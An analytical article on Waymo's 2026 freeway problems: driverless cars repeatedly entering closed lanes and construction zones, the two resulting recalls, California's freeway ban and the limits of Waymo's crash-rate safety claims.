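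Rear-end crashes are the most common kind on freeways, and Waymo's advantage in them is much smaller. It had 88 rear-end crashes with an injury, against 169 expected of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymo cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often. This helps explain the smaller advantage, because Waymo's software can keep a safe distance from the car in front but has less control over the driver behind. Waymo's record in single-vehicle crashes, which make up 21–26% of fatal crashes on freeways, is more encouraging. It had two such crashes with an injury, against 72 expected.

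Teoh and colleagues also checked the overall street figures independently, and counted 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile for driverless Waymo cars than for human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. They left freeways out of the human figures because, they said, Waymo did no driverless driving there in those years. That conflicts with Waymo's January 2024 announcement of driverless freeway trips for staff, but those trips probably made up too little of its mileage to change the result much. The study strengthens the case for Waymo's safety on streets but doesn't measure its safety on freeways.

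WSVN's *Waymo opens driverless rides to everyone in Miami, adds highway access* followed the highway news with Waymo's claim of 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries. Readers could reasonably take that figure as evidence about the highway service, but it almost certainly comes from an earlier edition of the same street comparison.

Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision, such as when a car enters a closed lane but hits nothing. Waymo could therefore report an excellent crash record in September 2026 and pause freeway rides nationwide two months later (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

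## Closed freeway lanes and the end of public freeway rides in 2026

Road crews close freeway lanes and ramps with signs, cones and flashing lights, usually for construction. A driver who misses the closure can drive at speed into an area with workers on foot and parked machinery. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes or ramps at least 24 times in 2026, counting only the events in the company's two recall filings. They hit nobody, but they kept entering closed areas after several attempts to fix the problem. Waymo stopped its public freeway service on 11 November, one day before the service's first anniversary.

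### The spring failures

The first known entries were in Phoenix, where one car drove past ramp-closure signs and into a construction zone on 11 April, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo described these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed in June and amended on 2 July. The closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have known about them before any car reached the signs. Its Field Safety Committee, which restricts driving after incidents, began a series of meetings on 20 April and limited freeway driving until the company had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

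Waymo had opened Miami's freeways to riders on 15 April, between the two Phoenix dates. It may not have known about the first entry by then, since the filing gives no date for its discovery. Even so, Waymo's chronology shows no restriction in the eight days between the first car's mistake and the next five.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where crews were working. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, as saying the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduced a post on X in which Slade wrote that the car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police, and that the cars were "not ready for highways".

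The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and this time Waymo halted freeway rides in all four regions that had them. The Safety Board, which also decides on recalls, asked for more information on 1 June and chose a recall on 8 June. The recall covered all 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect, which is expected because they all run the same software.

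### Two causes

Waymo said in the filing that its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It attributed the Phoenix entries to cars not recognising the signs. For the Bay Area it listed both causes, joined by "and/or", so the filing doesn't show how many of the seven cars had seen the closure and driven in anyway.

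A car can do that because driving software has to choose between imperfect paths. It typically gives each possible path penalties for things like coming close to another vehicle, braking hard or leaving the lane, then takes the path with the lowest total. Where a lane closes and traffic squeezes together, driving between two cones can have a lower total than staying beside a merging lorry if the penalty for crossing the line of cones is too small. Slade's description of lanes "all merging" would fit this, though one passenger's impression can't establish the cause.

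The two faults need different fixes. Better detection would help a car that fails to detect the closure, but one that already detects the cones needs better priorities instead.

### What Waymo changed in June

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and had it in every driverless car by 29 June. In the first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, the company promised only software improvements and "additional operational protocols", but it was more specific in the July amendment.

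Three of the changes should keep cars out of construction zones. Better recognition helps the software notice a closure, but engineers can't make it too sensitive, because crews often leave cones on the shoulder of an open road, and a car that brakes for those at 65 mph may cause a crash behind it. Waymo also gave construction zones a higher priority relative to other hazards. It can't sensibly forbid cars from ever hitting cones, because a car may have to drive through a few to escape a truck sliding into its lane.

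The third protection is better information about planned closures. If Waymo knows that a ramp will shut at 10 pm, it can send cars another way without relying on a camera to detect a sign. This is probably the most reliable of the three protections when the records are right. But crews start late, move their cones and close lanes at short notice after a crash.

The remaining changes limit the harm once a car is inside a construction zone. The car now slows down when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo did not give the new speed, but slowing from 65 to 35 mph would cut the distance needed for a hard stop by about 70%. Waymo also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in these zones and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car inside one.

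### When the cars came back

Waymo wrote in the amended filing that it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June, but press reports dated the return a month later. Holt reported on 29 July that the cars were starting to run on freeways again, and Barmann wrote the next day that they would be back on Bay Area freeways "in the coming days".

Both dates can be right if Waymo brought the service back in stages. The filing does not specify who was riding, so "freeway operations" could include empty cars and staff trips, which Waymo usually runs before carrying the public. On that reading, public freeway rides stopped for about ten weeks, and Waymo tried out the repaired software for about five weeks before readmitting riders. Barmann's "six-week recall" roughly matches the time from the June filing to the return of riders, but the freeway halt had begun a month before that filing.

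### Eleven more entries and a traffic break

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's second freeway recall, number 26E086, lists eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had changed its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The three cars involved on 9 November entered lanes that crews had marked with cones.

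The California DMV based its account on two incidents. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives the dates DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman supplied.

| Date | Waymo's second recall | California DMV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane events | No total given |
| 5 November | No separate entry reported | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
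| 6 November | Software change | A car tries to pass a police traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco |
| 9 November | Three cars enter coned-off lanes | Not mentioned |

If the DMV's date is right, the three cars near Burlingame are probably among Waymo's eight events, and another three made the same mistake four days later. Alternatively, both accounts may describe one incident, and one of the dates is wrong. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, placed the Burlingame entry "last week", which fits the 9th better than the 5th. But it also placed the traffic break "last week", which the DMV dates to the 6th. The date matters to the DMV's case because only an entry on the 9th would have come after the latest software change.

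In a traffic break, police cars weave across the lanes to slow or stop the vehicles behind them. Another driver filmed the Waymo car trying to get past, and the video spread widely. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. None of the reports makes clear whether Waymo counted this among its eight events.

The June remedy might not have helped here. Waymo said its improved response to emergency vehicles applies when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and nobody has reported construction at the traffic break. Closure data would not have helped either, since police set up traffic breaks as they need them. Waymo had fixed the situation that caused trouble in May, but its cars need to recognize more generally when people on the road have closed part of it.

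### California's restriction and the second recall

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It found that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment. Groveman told KQED that the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that had followed the 18 May incidents. Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets because the DMV used a power it had gained in April to restrict part of a service.

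The order has no end date. MyNewsLA reported that to get it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their operating domain. This requirement is broader than fixing the problems behind the two incidents. It also covers the traffic break, which a fix limited to construction zones could miss.

Waymo stopped public freeway rides in its other markets on the same day, although California's order did not apply there. The halt covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where freeway service had begun since the spring. The company told the Associated Press it was still testing on freeways with autonomous specialists at the wheel. This returned it to the stage it was at before January 2024, when its staff took their first rider-only freeway trips.

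Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* called this the second halt of the year in California. Waymo had reacted faster in the spring, when its committee restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered a closure. In the autumn, eight events over five weeks were followed by a software change and three more events, and the rides stopped only on the day the DMV acted. Waymo may have been preparing to stop anyway, but according to the public record, the regulator set the timing.

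Waymo filed the second recall on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth- or sixth-generation driving system. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reported in June that the first recall covered only the fifth. The sixth generation has different sensors, so new hardware alone evidently does not solve the problem. The second filing also describes the defect more broadly, referring to closed lanes where the June filing referred to construction zones.

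The company had no final remedy when it filed and is keeping the cars off freeways for now. Rivers reported on 30 November that the company was still working on a remedy.

### Why the cars fail together

Waymo's cars run the same software, so a cone layout that confuses one is likely to confuse others that arrive in similar conditions. The three cars near Burlingame are the clearest example, and all 13 spring entries fell on just three dates. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, by contrast, the next driver will usually read it correctly.

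This makes test mileage less informative than it looks. Suppose that one closure in 200 confuses the software and that ten cars pass each closure. After 1,000 passes, the fleet has met only 100 different closures, and the chance that it has had no failures is about 61% (0.995^100). An engineer who treated the 1,000 passes as independent would put that chance below 1% and wrongly take a clean record as strong evidence. When the software meets a closure that confuses it, up to ten cars may drive in.

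A better test would count the different closures the cars had handled as well as the miles. Waymo may do this internally, but its public case for opening freeways rested on "millions of miles". The staff-only stage was particularly likely to miss the problem if employees mostly repeated the same routes when crews were not working.

Shared software also has advantages. Waymo updated its whole fleet in two weeks in June, and nobody could retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly. After one car wrongly enters a closure, Waymo could also send every other car around the site. But the software or a remote assistant would have to detect the mistake within minutes, and a car that failed to recognise a closure is unlikely to report it.

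### How far the clean crash record answers the criticism

Waymo said that none of the November freeway events caused a collision or injury, and Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported the same of the 13 spring events. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the recalls were voluntary and "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", and that Waymo's data showed the company was making roads safer.

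None of the 24 entries led to a collision, but 24 are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. If each entry had a 12% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 24. That calculation assumes the entries were independent, but several cars entered on the same day and may have met the same conditions, so the evidence is even weaker.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers does not settle the matter either, because it counts only crashes. A fair comparison would need the rate at which human drivers enter closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's replies did not include. Human drivers do this too, sometimes while drunk or looking at a phone, so Waymo could conceivably compare well.

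The recalls were "voluntary" only in the sense that Waymo decided on them itself. A company that finds a safety defect in its product must notify the regulator, and in its letter acknowledging the June recall, NHTSA (2026) wrote that Waymo would conduct it "pursuant to Federal law". The halt outside California is better evidence of caution, because the California order did not require it.

Reporters were more critical than Waymo, and some claimed more than the evidence supported. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* contrasted a rider's fear of dying with Waymo's offer of three free rides. That is a fair criticism of how the company treated a frightened customer, but it has little to do with how often the cars fail. Wilkins wrote that Waymo was "struggling to bring its self-driving cars to heel", which is too sweeping for a company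 that provides over half a million street trips a week. Rivers's complaint was narrower and more convincing. Most people can be relied on not to overtake on the shoulder and to stop when the police tell them to, but Waymo's cars had trouble with both.

The Associated Press report and the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) quote only Waymo and officials, and no independent safety engineer. Philip Koopman's point about tickets, that what matters is what happens after a notice, is a useful standard here. Waymo does poorly by it, because its cars entered closed lanes again after the changes it made in April, in June and on 6 November. Waymo has also issued recalls over flooded roads, officers' hand signals and stopped school buses, and NHTSA is investigating whether the school-bus update failed.

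The DMV's judgement therefore seems right, even without an injury. It had to decide whether road workers should bear the risk of another failed repair, and the previous repairs gave it little reason to expect the next one to work. That decision did not require showing that Waymo's cars crash more often than human drivers.

The June remedy may still have helped, even though entries into closed lanes rose from about two a month to about three. Waymo's filings list 13 in the six months of public freeway service before the May halt and 11 in the three and a half months after riders returned. But the service had also grown, and without the number of freeway miles or closures in each period, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the cars had become better at avoiding closed lanes.
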